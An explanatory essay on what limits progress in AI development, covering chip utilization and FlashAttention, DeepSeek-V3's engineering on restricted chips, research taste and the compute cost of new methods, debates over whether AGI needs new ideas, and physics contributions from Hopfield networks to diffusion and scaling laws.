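Even a chip that never fails does far less arithmetic than it could. Training Llama 3 used 38–43% of the chips' peak speed, a share called utilization. Chips lose time exchanging data with each other, waiting for their turn in the pipeline, and waiting for their own memory.

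An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but it can read only about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its main memory. To stay busy, it therefore has to do

989 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 295 operations for every byte it reads.

Multiplying two large matrices easily meets this requirement. If each has n rows and n columns, the chip does about 2n³ operations and moves 6n² bytes (three matrices at two bytes per entry), which is about n/3 operations per byte. With n = 4,096, that is about 1,365 operations per byte. Adding the same matrices takes only one operation for every six bytes moved, so the chip can reach at most 0.06% of its peak speed. Engineers call the multiplication compute-bound and the addition memory-bound.

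Newer chips have a higher ratio of operations to bytes read. According to *LatentMoE* (2026), Nvidia's GB200 does 10,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers and reads eight trillion bytes, so it can do 1,250 operations for each byte it reads. But a 4-bit number takes up a quarter as much memory as a 16-bit one, so the ratio per number has hardly changed, from about 590 operations for 16-bit numbers to 625 for 4-bit ones. The memory problem has therefore become worse mainly for the parts of a model that engineers cannot safely store in so few bits.

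Generating text uses chips even less efficiently than training. To write one token for one user, the chip reads every active weight and does about two operations with it, or one per byte if the weights are 16-bit. Serving many users at once helps, because the chip can use each weight several times per reading. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from Reflection AI, describes another remedy, in which a small model predicts the next seven tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass. This made the large model generate text 1.9 to 3.0 times as fast, without changing the probabilities of its answers. Predicting further ahead was usually slower, because the later tokens were rarely right and checking them took time.

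### How FlashAttention saves time by doing more arithmetic

Attention is the part of a language model that compares each token with the others in a passage. For a passage of N tokens, it produces an N × N table of scores. A step called softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1, and the model uses these to take a weighted average of information about the tokens. Standard programs wrote the whole table of scores to main memory, read it back for the softmax, wrote the weights to memory, and read those back for the average.

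In *FlashAttention*, Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) avoided storing the table in main memory. They targeted the A100, an older Nvidia accelerator whose main memory moves up to two trillion bytes a second. The small memories beside its processors move about 19 trillion, but together they hold only about 20 megabytes. So the kernel loads the inputs in blocks, calculates one small tile of the table at a time, adds that tile's contribution to the average, and discards the tile.

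The difficulty is that softmax needs the sum over a whole row, while the kernel sees only part of it at once. It keeps two running values for each row, the largest score so far, m, and the sum ℓ of e^(score − m). When a new block arrives, it combines the old and new values:

m = max(m₁, m₂)
ℓ = e^(m₁ − m) × ℓ₁ + e^(m₂ − m) × ℓ₂

Suppose a row holds the scores 1, 2 and 3, and the first block contains the first two. Then m₁ = 2 and ℓ₁ = e^(−1) + 1 = 1.368. The second block gives m₂ = 3 and ℓ₂ = 1. Combining them gives m = 3 and ℓ = 0.368 × 1.368 + 1 = 1.503, the same values as reading the whole row at once.

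Training needs the table a second time, when the program works out how to correct the weights. FlashAttention recalculates it, which takes less time than reading it from memory. Dao and colleagues measured the effect on a medium-sized version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic (billions of operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
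| Main-memory traffic (gigabytes) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

The kernel did 13% more arithmetic but finished almost six times as fast. The gain for a whole model was smaller because attention is only part of the work. GPT-2 trained up to three times as fast as with common programs, and another model, BERT-large, trained in 15% less time than the existing speed record.

A kernel like this needs reworking for each new generation of chips. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that the best way to divide the table depends on the size of the on-chip memory, and that some of the gains in FlashAttention's third version need 8-bit arithmetic, which the A100 lacks. In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) improved on the fourth version for Nvidia's B200, where the matrix multiplications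 already ran efficiently and steps such as the softmax limited speed. They replaced the running maximum with a fixed number, which avoided some of the corrections. Average speed rose by 7.3%, although one of the four types of calculation they tested became 1.5% slower. Specialists improving attention on an established chip may now be working for small percentage gains, whereas the first version of FlashAttention made it several times faster.

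### What higher utilization is worth

Suppose a company plans a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 13 times as many as Llama 3 needed, on 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilization it takes

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40) ≈ 12.6 million seconds, or 146 days.

At 50%, it takes 117 days. Saving those 29 days frees about 70 million chip-hours, worth $140 million at a rent of $2 per chip-hour. The company would need 25,000 more chips to finish as early without improving the software.

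This calculation assumes that no chip fails. If the run loses as much time to failures as Salpekar and colleagues first found at this scale, it takes 332 days instead of 146. With their new method, it takes 183. At 100,000 chips, good recovery software can therefore save more time than a large gain in utilization.

Published utilization has not clearly risen since Llama 3. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 368 trillion operations a second per H100 when training the DeepSeek-V3 design with Nvidia's software. The test used 8-bit numbers, and this speed is about 19% of the chip's 8-bit peak, or 37% of its 16-bit peak, which is half as high. The newer GB200 reached 1,048 trillion. *Mecellem Models* (2026) describes a project that trained Turkish legal models on a Spanish supercomputer and reached about 20% of the H100's 16-bit peak.

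Engineers can also improve a training job while it is under way. Wan and colleagues describe a ByteDance job on 1,000 chips that went through 28 runs in ten days, with utilization rising as engineers changed how they split the model and added faster kernels.

### How DeepSeek trained V3 on restricted chips

DeepSeek's engineers had to work with the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. Its links to other chips in the same server carried 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. DeepSeek trained V3 on only 2,048 H800s, and the model's mixture-of-experts design required so much communication that moving tokens between experts took about as long as the arithmetic, according to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). If the chips hadn't done both at the same time, they would have spent roughly half their time moving tokens.

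The engineers wrote their own training software and changed both the program and the model:

- They avoided tensor parallelism in training, since it needs the fast links that the H800 lacked.
- They designed a pipeline called DualPipe, which feeds in text from both ends. While a chip calculates for one batch, it exchanges messages for another. In return, each chip has to hold two sets of weights.
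- They limited where tokens could go. Each token used eight of the 256 experts in a layer, and these were spread over eight servers. The routing program could choose experts on at most four servers, because links between servers were about a third as fast as those inside them.
- They reserved 20 of each chip's processors for communication and wrote some of the instructions in PTX, a language close to the chip's own machine code.
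- They did most matrix multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles its speed.

Using 8-bit numbers could have ruined the model without causing a crash. The engineers found that the H800 kept running totals to only about 14 bits of precision, which caused errors of nearly 2% in a test that added up 4,096 products at a time. So they moved each partial total to more precise arithmetic units after every 128 products. In trial runs on two smaller models, training error stayed within 0.25% of what 16-bit training gave. This work needed a performance engineer who knew the chip well enough to find the problem, and a research engineer who could run the comparisons to show that the solution was safe.

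In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), who worked on the model, put its utilization at 39–44%, depending on how the arithmetic in attention is counted. This is about what Meta achieved on unrestricted chips, although DeepSeek's use of 8-bit numbers raises its figure, which is measured against the chips' peak speed for 16-bit numbers. They also estimate that V3 needed about 250 billion operations per token of training text, compared with 2,448 billion for the largest Llama 3 model. Most of the saving therefore came from the model's design, which uses a small part of the network at a time. That design was a research achievement, but it would have been much less useful if the chips had spent half their time exchanging messages.

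DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours and cost $5.576 million, at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. This figure covers only the rent for the official run, so it excludes salaries, earlier research and trial runs, and the cost of training the R1 model, whose reasoning V3 partly learned to imitate. A newcomer with $5.6 million could rent the same number of chip-hours but would not have the kernels or know which design to train.

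DeepSeek has since tried to make this work easier to repeat. Without special kernels, its V4 design would have needed hundreds of small operations, each accessing memory separately. Its engineers replaced most of them with kernels written in TileLang, a programming language that makes fast kernels easier to write. They also combined the arithmetic and messages of each expert layer into one kernel, which made text generation 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast in general use. They tested this method on Nvidia and Huawei chips. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) later reported that most layers used only 11 kernels while generating text.

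### Carmack's short program

John Carmack, who programmed the video game *Doom* and later founded the AGI company Keen Technologies, said in a 2022 interview with Lex Fridman that the program for AGI would likely be "tens of thousands of lines of code, not millions" (transcript by transcript.lol). One person could conceivably write that much.

The central ideas in today's systems can usually be stated briefly. Dao and colleagues set out the main FlashAttention procedure in 16 lines, and DeepSeek describes the rule that adjusts most of V4's weights in nine. But a lot of other software has to work before those lines are useful. Reflection AI trained Beam by trial and error on about 10,500 accelerators for four weeks, and the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks in that time. The company needed software to train the model, run it, give it isolated computers to work on, score its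 attempts, schedule the chips and recover from failures. Meta rewrote parts of Nvidia's communication library for Llama 3, and DeepSeek wrote a whole training framework.

Carmack's estimate is easier to reconcile with these systems if it covers only the learning method and not the libraries beneath it. He may also be right that AGI will need a different method and much less computing power, in which case much of the surrounding software would be unnecessary. If 30,000 lines are enough, the main difficulty is knowing what to write, and the shortage is of ideas more than of programmers. Carmack has since turned to research. According to Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), he has been working on a robot that plays a real Atari console with a camera and a mechanical joystick, and on learning problems that he considers unsolved.

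### Which of the three skills has been scarce

Performance engineering is the programming skill most likely to limit the building of advanced AI. Companies have even written near-machine code by hand to get more out of their chips, and DeepSeek worked on TileLang partly to reduce its need for this skill. Results also vary widely. The Turkish legal project got about 20% utilization, while the Megatron Core tests got 37% with the same Nvidia library. Skill may not explain all of the difference, since the Turkish project's models were far smaller and each chip had less work to do.

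General software engineering looks less scarce. It is essential for training on 100,000 chips, but many companies know how to build reliable systems, and much of the demand at AI companies is for work other than building models. Denain and Hutcheson found that in March 2026, 17% of OpenAI's vacancies were for technical jobs helping customers adopt AI, more than twice the share for research.

It is harder to tell how scarce research engineering is. A slow program lowers the utilization figures, but nobody may ever notice that an experiment gave the wrong answer. Teams also publish the methods that worked, but rarely the good ideas they dropped because of a faulty test.

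The shortage of performance engineers matters less because many companies can use one team's code. Five people wrote the first FlashAttention and released it, so anyone with suitable chips could use it. A laboratory still needs specialists when it adopts a new chip or an unusual design, although AI systems are taking over some of that work. Specialists can make a run at 40% utilization at most two and a half times as fast if the chips and the calculation stay the same. Changing the model's design can save more, as V3's did by cutting the arithmetic per token to about a tenth of Llama 3's.

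## Machine learning research: how new methods are found and passed on

Machine learning researchers try to get a better model from the same compute by changing the design of the network, the rule that adjusts its weights or the mixture of text it learns from. These changes alter the model's answers, whereas FlashAttention gave the same answers as the programs it replaced, only faster. Researchers can rarely tell in advance whether a change will help, so much of the job is choosing what to test and deciding how far to trust the result.

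### From an idea to the final training run

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described the process in *Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer*, a joint interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Researchers try many ideas on small models, repeat the ones that work on medium-sized models, test those that still work in larger experiments, and add a batch of them to the next model. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models), estimated that an idea a brilliant researcher feels certain about has a 2% chance of success.

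With odds like these, it pays to test cheaply. Dean recommended working at a thousandth of full scale, where a hundred tests use a tenth of the compute of one full run. If every idea has Shazeer's 2% chance, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the hundred works is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

Small tests can mislead by chance. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights end with slightly different scores, so if a laboratory tests a hundred useless changes, the best will typically look about two and a half standard deviations better than it is. Repeating the test with new starting weights reveals most of these false improvements.

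Small tests can also mislead because some methods work better on large models. Suppose idea A makes training 1.3 times as efficient at any scale. Idea B does slightly worse than the existing method on small models, but its advantage grows with compute:

| Compute, relative to the first test | Efficiency with idea A | Efficiency with idea B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
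| 100 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

A laboratory that stops after the first test keeps A and drops B. Two more tests, at ten and a hundred times the compute, show the trend before anyone pays for a full run.

A good idea also needs a lot of work before it reaches a finished model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists the other steps: writing evaluations, building software to test the idea at scale, catching bugs and unsafe behaviour, and fitting the idea into a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up the whole process. The largest runs happen only once, so researchers can't average results over repeated runs. Shazeer's remedy was to put brilliant people in a room to work out why the model is or isn't improving.

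### Research taste

Researchers call the ability to make these choices well "research taste". *TastyBench*, a test of taste in language models, divides it into strategic taste (choosing which problem to work on) and tactical taste (designing experiments and interpreting the results). At a frontier laboratory, taste largely means choosing experiments whose results will still be useful at scale.

It is hard to predict from a description alone which research idea will work better. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) gave 25 specialists in language processing pairs of competing ideas and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. On 45 difficult pairs, the specialists were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. Researchers may still have good judgment about which ideas to pursue, because in their own work they see early results and can change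 course, which the specialists in the study could not.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured the tactical part under more realistic conditions. They defined it by how much compute a researcher saves, so a researcher who reaches a given score in 20 chip-hours has twice the taste of one who needs 40. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia, and set eight research tasks. They keep these tasks secret but published a similar, unused one, in which the researcher chooses 500 million tokens for training a small model from about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. The experts could only describe experiments, and an AI system wrote the code and ran it on a single H100, for up to 40 hours of chip time.

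The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. They usually changed one thing at a time. Of their final entries, 72% combined published components, 20% followed an existing recipe, and 8% altered a component, but none contained a part that was new to the literature.

The best AI model in the test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, needed less compute than the best expert on each task, by a factor of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). However, these tasks had quick, clean scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of them, two older models became roughly half as efficient relative to the experts, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. Everything also ran on one chip, so the test could not show who is good at predicting what will work on ten thousand chips.

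Choosing a problem is harder to score. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with what research communities went on to do in four areas, including machine learning systems and code generation. The agents fell well short, though they were better at finding the directions a community worked on than at turning these into the concrete approaches it pursued. But an agent with a better idea that nobody took up would also score badly on this test.

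### What it costs to find a new method

Researchers with good taste can find some new methods without a large data centre. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those that came through their predecessors. He read the paper that introduced each one, added up the compute for all the models trained in it, and noted how much hardware the researchers had used. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, and about half with no more operations than OpenAI needed to train GPT-2 in 2019.

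Some of his figures are easier to grasp as the time the same experiments would take on eight H100s at 40% utilization:

| Innovation | Operations | Time on eight H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer (2017) | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 3.5 hours |
| FlashAttention (2022) | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.3 days |
| Chinchilla scaling laws, on dividing compute between model size and data (2022) | 1.05 × 10²³ | About a year |
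| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead (2024) | 3.85 × 10²³ | Nearly four years |

Of the 36 innovations, 18 took fewer than 10²¹ operations, but six of these ran on hardware equivalent to more than eight H100s. These six were methods for splitting work over many chips, so they needed a large cluster for a short time. Barnett has no hardware figure for 13 of the 36, including several of the most demanding, so he may overstate how many innovations could have been developed on eight H100s.

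He counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts, later tests at larger scale, and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year. If these trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s.

### Which methods pay off at scale

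Barnett's list gives the Transformer the same weight as a small change to the tokenizer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) instead measures each method's compute-equivalent gain. A method that reaches the old result with a tenth of the compute has a gain of 10.

In one study, researchers removed modern components from small Transformers one at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed. For most components, the increase was less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains, including the gain from switching to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the actual gain was 7.9-fold.

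Then they trained both designs at a range of sizes. A model's error tends to fall towards a floor as compute C increases. If the part above the floor falls as C^(−a) for the old design and C^(−b) for the new one, the gain from switching is proportional to

C^(1 − a/b).

When a and b are equal, the exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. But if a is 0.075 and b is 0.1, for example, the gain grows as C^0.25, so ten thousand times as much compute makes it ten times as large. Gundlach and colleagues found that LSTMs and Transformers differ in this way. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one, and they estimated it at about 77-fold for the amounts of compute researchers used in 2017. The smaller changes since then showed almost no such difference.

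In 2020, researchers at OpenAI worked out how to divide compute between a larger model and more data, but they gave too little to data, partly because they had experimented on small models. The mistake mattered little at the sizes they tested but more at larger ones. The Chinchilla scaling laws corrected it two years later.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the compute budgets of 2023 and attributed a 352-fold gain to the Transformer, a 3.7-fold gain to Chinchilla and a 2.6-fold gain to everything else they included. Together these multiply to a gain of roughly 3,400-fold. The researchers compared the gains on a logarithmic scale because they multiply, and on that scale the Transformer and Chinchilla make up 88% of the total.

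The main weakness is the extrapolation from small models to much larger ones. The largest Transformer tested had 29 million parameters, and the largest Llama 3 model has about 14,000 times as many. Changing the difference in exponents by 25% either way still left the two main innovations accounting for most of the gain, but the exact multiples could change a good deal. Few people have studied how best to scale up an LSTM, so better settings might narrow its gap with the Transformer.

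They also left out experiments on data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined the standard model designs and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer designs only 3.7-fold. Their models were small too, and they suspect that careful filtering matters less for a large model, which has room for mediocre text. They also think many design changes helped mainly by keeping large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that small experiments cannot detect.

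Barnett's results are consistent with those of Gundlach and colleagues, because he measured how much compute it took to first show that a method works and they measured how valuable it was later. The Transformer took some of the least compute on his list and was by far the most valuable innovation on theirs. Chinchilla needed about 2,600 times as many operations as the Transformer. Scher (2026), who cites both studies in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, similarly says that a small cluster is enough to test many ideas, but that finding out which ones hold up at scale takes much more compute. So a team with eight chips can invent an important method but may need a laboratory with a hundred thousand chips to learn how important it is, and that laboratory still needs somebody with the judgment to pick the method out of hundreds.

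### Recipes and the people who carry them

Researchers call the full set of choices behind a model its recipe. It includes the model's size, the proportions of different kinds of data, the order of the training stages, and many settings and tricks. Much of it is tacit knowledge, because papers rarely record what the team tried and dropped.

Even the known settings can be hard to get right. Gundlach and colleagues could hardly train a Transformer with SGD, an older rule for adjusting the weights, once they processed more than 128 passages at a time. Others have since found that with the right settings SGD comes close to Adam, the usual rule, though researchers had long thought it inferior for Transformers. A researcher could easily draw the wrong conclusion about SGD without knowing those settings, and someone who knew them could have saved both groups weeks of failed runs.

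华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* (2026), which also appeared in the Chinese outlet 36Kr, describes how methods move between companies with staff. One complete experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan or more, so someone who already knows what fails can save a company far more than their salary. In 2024 Zhou Chang, who had run pre-training on images and text at Alibaba, joined ByteDance. According to 36Kr, his move quickly brought ByteDance a breakthrough in image-and-text models and laid the basis for its video generator, Seedance. Cheng Ye'an, a core contributor to two of Zhipu's GLM models, moved to Moonshot and is listed as an author on its K3 report. He worked mainly on post-training for coding agents, which had been a strength of Zhipu's.

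Some knowledge spreads even when nobody changes jobs, because candidates describe their team's methods in interviews with competitors. ByteDance keeps two teams of similar ability in its most important research areas, so that one can carry on if a rival hires the other.

36Kr relies largely on recruiters and unnamed insiders, and recruiters benefit from the belief that one person can make the difference. ByteDance also had plenty of chips and data when Zhou arrived. Still, a company would be unlikely to pay for a duplicate team if it could just write the method down.

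### How quickly rivals catch up

The knowledge behind a new method can spread within months. Academics at the University of Washington came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 in seven months. They already knew a great deal about proteins, and DeepMind had outlined its approach at a conference. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, which had learned through trial and error to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI did not publish the training method. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, and explained how it had trained it. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

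One reason for this speed may be that once one group succeeds, everyone else knows the goal is reachable. Rivals may also have been working on the same thing already. Before o1 came out, Patel reported in *Will scaling work* that almost all the researchers he spoke to at large laboratories were confident they could get models to improve through self-play, in which a model learns from judging its own attempts. They wouldn't tell him how, because the details were confidential. Four months is therefore a poor guide to how long a newcomer starting from nothing would need, since it is the time a well-prepared competitor took to finish.

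Developers who copy a method also still have to do much of the work themselves. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. They would need far fewer experiments if they could take over a finished recipe. A rival can learn the main idea from a product or a paper, but it has to find the settings that suit its own chips, data and model, or hire somebody who knows them.

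### Does AGI need new ideas?

John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, liked to estimate what human-level AI would take. In one version, it would take 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project, with the Einsteins coming first, though the numbers vary between accounts. If he was right, even unlimited chips and good engineers would not be enough.

In a November 2025 interview, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expected another age of research from 2026 (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). During the age of scaling, companies could reliably improve models by adding compute and data to a known method. He now thinks models have to learn more efficiently, as people do, and says he has ideas about how but cannot discuss them freely.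 The Decoder (2025) reports that he later clarified that current methods would keep improving models, but that something important would still be missing.

Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found a company of his own, goes further. He regards language models as a dead end on the way to human-level AI, the term he prefers to AGI. One of his arguments concerns errors. If a model has a probability e of going wrong at each token and can never recover, the chance that an answer of n tokens is right is

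(1 − e)ⁿ.

Yann LeCun argues that if a language model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error at each token, the chance that a 10,000-token answer is correct is less than one in 20,000. His other main argument is that text is too narrow a source to learn from. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in roughly two million bytes a second through the eyes. This comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, as much as all the text used to train a large language model. LeCun wants systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen in the world.

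People on the other side think known methods and more scale will be enough. The pseudonymous writer Gwern attributes progress in deep learning to compute, data, and trial and error. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) addresses one of the main objections, that today's methods would need millions of worked examples from every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that the need for data will slow progress but not stop it. Dean's view is somewhere in between. He told the podcast Latent Space that scaling was never blind, because Transformers, reinforcement learning, better chips and other advances had to multiply together.

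Results from 2026 have weakened LeCun's argument about errors more than his other arguments. OpenAI's models have produced long computer-checked proofs, which would be nearly impossible if the models couldn't recover from mistakes. In TasteVal, 43% of runs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were still improving their solution after 30 hours of chip time, compared with 21% for the older GPT-5. These results don't test his argument about experience, because none of the tasks requires a system to act in the physical world.

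The same results fit Sutskever's forecast that current methods would keep improving. They don't test his claim about what is missing, because a system can beat experts at choosing experiments without being able to learn a new skill from a few examples. The results count more heavily against McCarthy's order of events. He wanted to postpone spending on this scale until after the breakthroughs, but companies have already used it to build systems that do original mathematics.

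The case for known methods has gained the most support, but the TasteVal results are also a reason for caution. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final entries and about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs, and found no invented component in any of them. The human experts had invented nothing either, so the tasks may not have required invention. But most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured came from the Transformer, which its inventors could test in a few hours on hardware that many universities own today. If AGI needs another idea like that, progress may depend less on compute than on somebody thinking of it.

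## Physics and mathematics: what they contributed and whether they are required

Several ideas in machine learning came from physics, and many theoretical physicists have moved to the leading AI companies. This may be because building advanced AI requires knowledge of physics, or because the work suits people who think as physicists do, regardless of what they know. Examining what physics contributed helps to distinguish between these explanations.

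### Networks that settle like magnets

In October 2024, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave the Nobel Prize in Physics to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks. Hopfield is a physicist, and he drew on the theory of magnetic materials, according to the Academy's background article, *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024). Each atom in such a material is a tiny magnet that influences its neighbours, and the atoms tend to settle into arrangements with low energy. In 1982 Hopfield described a network that behaves in the same way. Each node is either on (s = 1) or off (s = 0), each pair of nodes i and j has a connection of strength w, and the energy of the whole network is

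E = −Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

where the sum runs over all pairs. To store a pattern, a program adjusts the connections until that pattern has low energy. To repair a damaged pattern, it goes through the nodes one by one and switches any node whose change would lower the energy.

Suppose nodes A and B have a connection of strength 2, and each has a connection of strength −1 to node C. The stored pattern, with A and B on and C off, has energy −2. A damaged copy with only A on has energy 0. Switching B on lowers the energy to −2, and switching C on as well would raise it to 0, so the network stops at the stored pattern. Hopfield's own network had 30 nodes and 435 connections. He also tried 100 nodes, but his computer could not handle that many.

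Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski turned this into the Boltzmann machine, in which chance partly decides whether a node switches. If the machine runs for long enough, the probability of finding it in a given state depends only on the energy of that state, by a formula that Ludwig Boltzmann had used for gases in the nineteenth century:

P = e^(−E) ÷ Z

Here Z is the sum of e^(−E) over all possible states. In the three-node example, the stored pattern is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as any state with energy 0.

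In his Nobel lecture, *Boltzmann Machines*, Hinton (2024) explained how a Boltzmann machine learns. The machine first processes real images, and the program strengthens the connections between nodes that are on together. The machine then runs without images, and the program weakens the connections between nodes that are on together. Repeating these steps makes the patterns the machine produces on its own more like those in the real images.

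The original Boltzmann machine was far too slow for large networks. Hinton later found a faster version with fewer connections, and between 2006 and 2011 researchers used stacks of these faster machines to give deep networks good starting weights. By 2012 the method was improving speech recognition on Android phones. Researchers then found other ways to set the starting weights and stopped using Boltzmann machines. Hinton calls them "historical enzymes" because they helped bring about a change and then were no longer needed. Today's language models still use Boltzmann's formula, since softmax has the same form, but statisticians use it too.

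Hinton, who had a degree in experimental psychology and a doctorate in AI, was not a physicist. *Moving boundaries* (2024), an appreciation of Hopfield, notes that Sejnowski had been Hopfield's student and that Hinton's doctoral supervisor was a theoretical chemist. So Hinton could have learned the physics from the people he worked with.

### Running diffusion backwards

Adding up the sum Z is impractical even for a network of 100 on-off nodes, which has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. Similar sums arise in many other flexible models of images or sounds. *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) avoided this problem with an idea from the physics of systems that are still changing.

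They destroyed the structure in an image slowly, in many small steps, and trained a network to reverse each step. In one version, every step shrinks each pixel's value slightly and adds a little random noise:

new value = √(1 − β) × old value + √β × noise

With β = 0.01, a pixel keeps 99.5% of its value after one step but only 0.7% after 1,000, when the image is almost pure noise. Nobody could guess the original from that in a single step. But the mathematician William Feller had shown in 1949 that if the steps are small enough, each reverse step has the same mathematical form as a forward one. The network therefore only has to estimate the average and spread of a small change. To make a new image, the program starts from noise and applies the reverse steps in turn.

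Physics also helped them work out how probable a given image is under the model. They compared the probability of the path from image to noise with the probability of the same path in reverse, and averaged the ratio over many paths. This method follows an equation the physicist Christopher Jarzynski published in 1997. If the change from image to noise is infinitely slow, the two probabilities can be made equal and a single path is enough.

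Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits and small photographs. Other researchers, among them Ho, Jain and Abbeel in 2020, developed it into the diffusion models that now produce images and video. AlphaFold 3 uses diffusion to place the atoms of a molecule. Diffusion probably owes more to knowledge of physics than any other technique in current use. Yet a programmer can train a diffusion model today without knowing Jarzynski's work, because the inventors published the method and others have written software for it.

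### A gas law for language models

Scaling laws owe less to what physicists know. Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of Anthropic, spent the first 15 years of his career as a theoretical physicist, according to Hertz Foundation's *Jared Kaplan, PhD*. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and measured their error on text held back from training. When neither data nor training time was the limit, the error L depended on the number of parameters N roughly as

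L = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076

This gives an error of 2.38 for a model with one billion parameters and 1.99 for one with ten billion. Making a model ten times larger always reduces the error by about 16%, because 10^(−0.076) ≈ 0.84. The error is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so in this example the typical p rises from about 9% to 14%. Halving the error would take a model about 9,000 times as large.

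The search for the few quantities that matter over a very wide range resembles physics, though this formula uses no quantum mechanics or theory of heat. When Kaplan and colleagues did not count the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, models with different numbers of layers fell on almost the same line. With those parameters counted, the number of layers had seemed to have a strong effect of its own. They could also vary the ratio of a network's width to its depth 40-fold with little effect on the error.

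Kaplan and colleagues compared their scaling laws to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without any detail about its molecules. Physicists later derived the gas law from the statistics of molecules. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no solid theory for any of their scaling laws, which made it hard to know when to trust them.

### How the advice turned out to be wrong

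The group also advised developers to spend extra compute mainly on larger models. For ten times the compute, it recommended about 5.4 times as many parameters and only 1.9 times as much text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found, unlike Kaplan's group, that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large. They attributed the difference to the small size of many of Kaplan's models and to the learning rate, which normally falls during a run. Kaplan's group had used the same learning-rate schedule for all runs, whatever their length. A model measured partway through a long schedule still has a high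 learning rate and does worse than one whose schedule was meant to end there, so training on less text looked less effective than it was.

To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a new model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as Gopher. A rough rule puts training compute at 6ND operations, where D is the number of tokens:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
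| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Compute by the rough rule | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Score on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |

Chinchilla also did better on most other tests and, being smaller, needed much less compute to run. It can therefore be worth training a still smaller model on even more text, which takes extra compute during training but saves some every time somebody uses the model.

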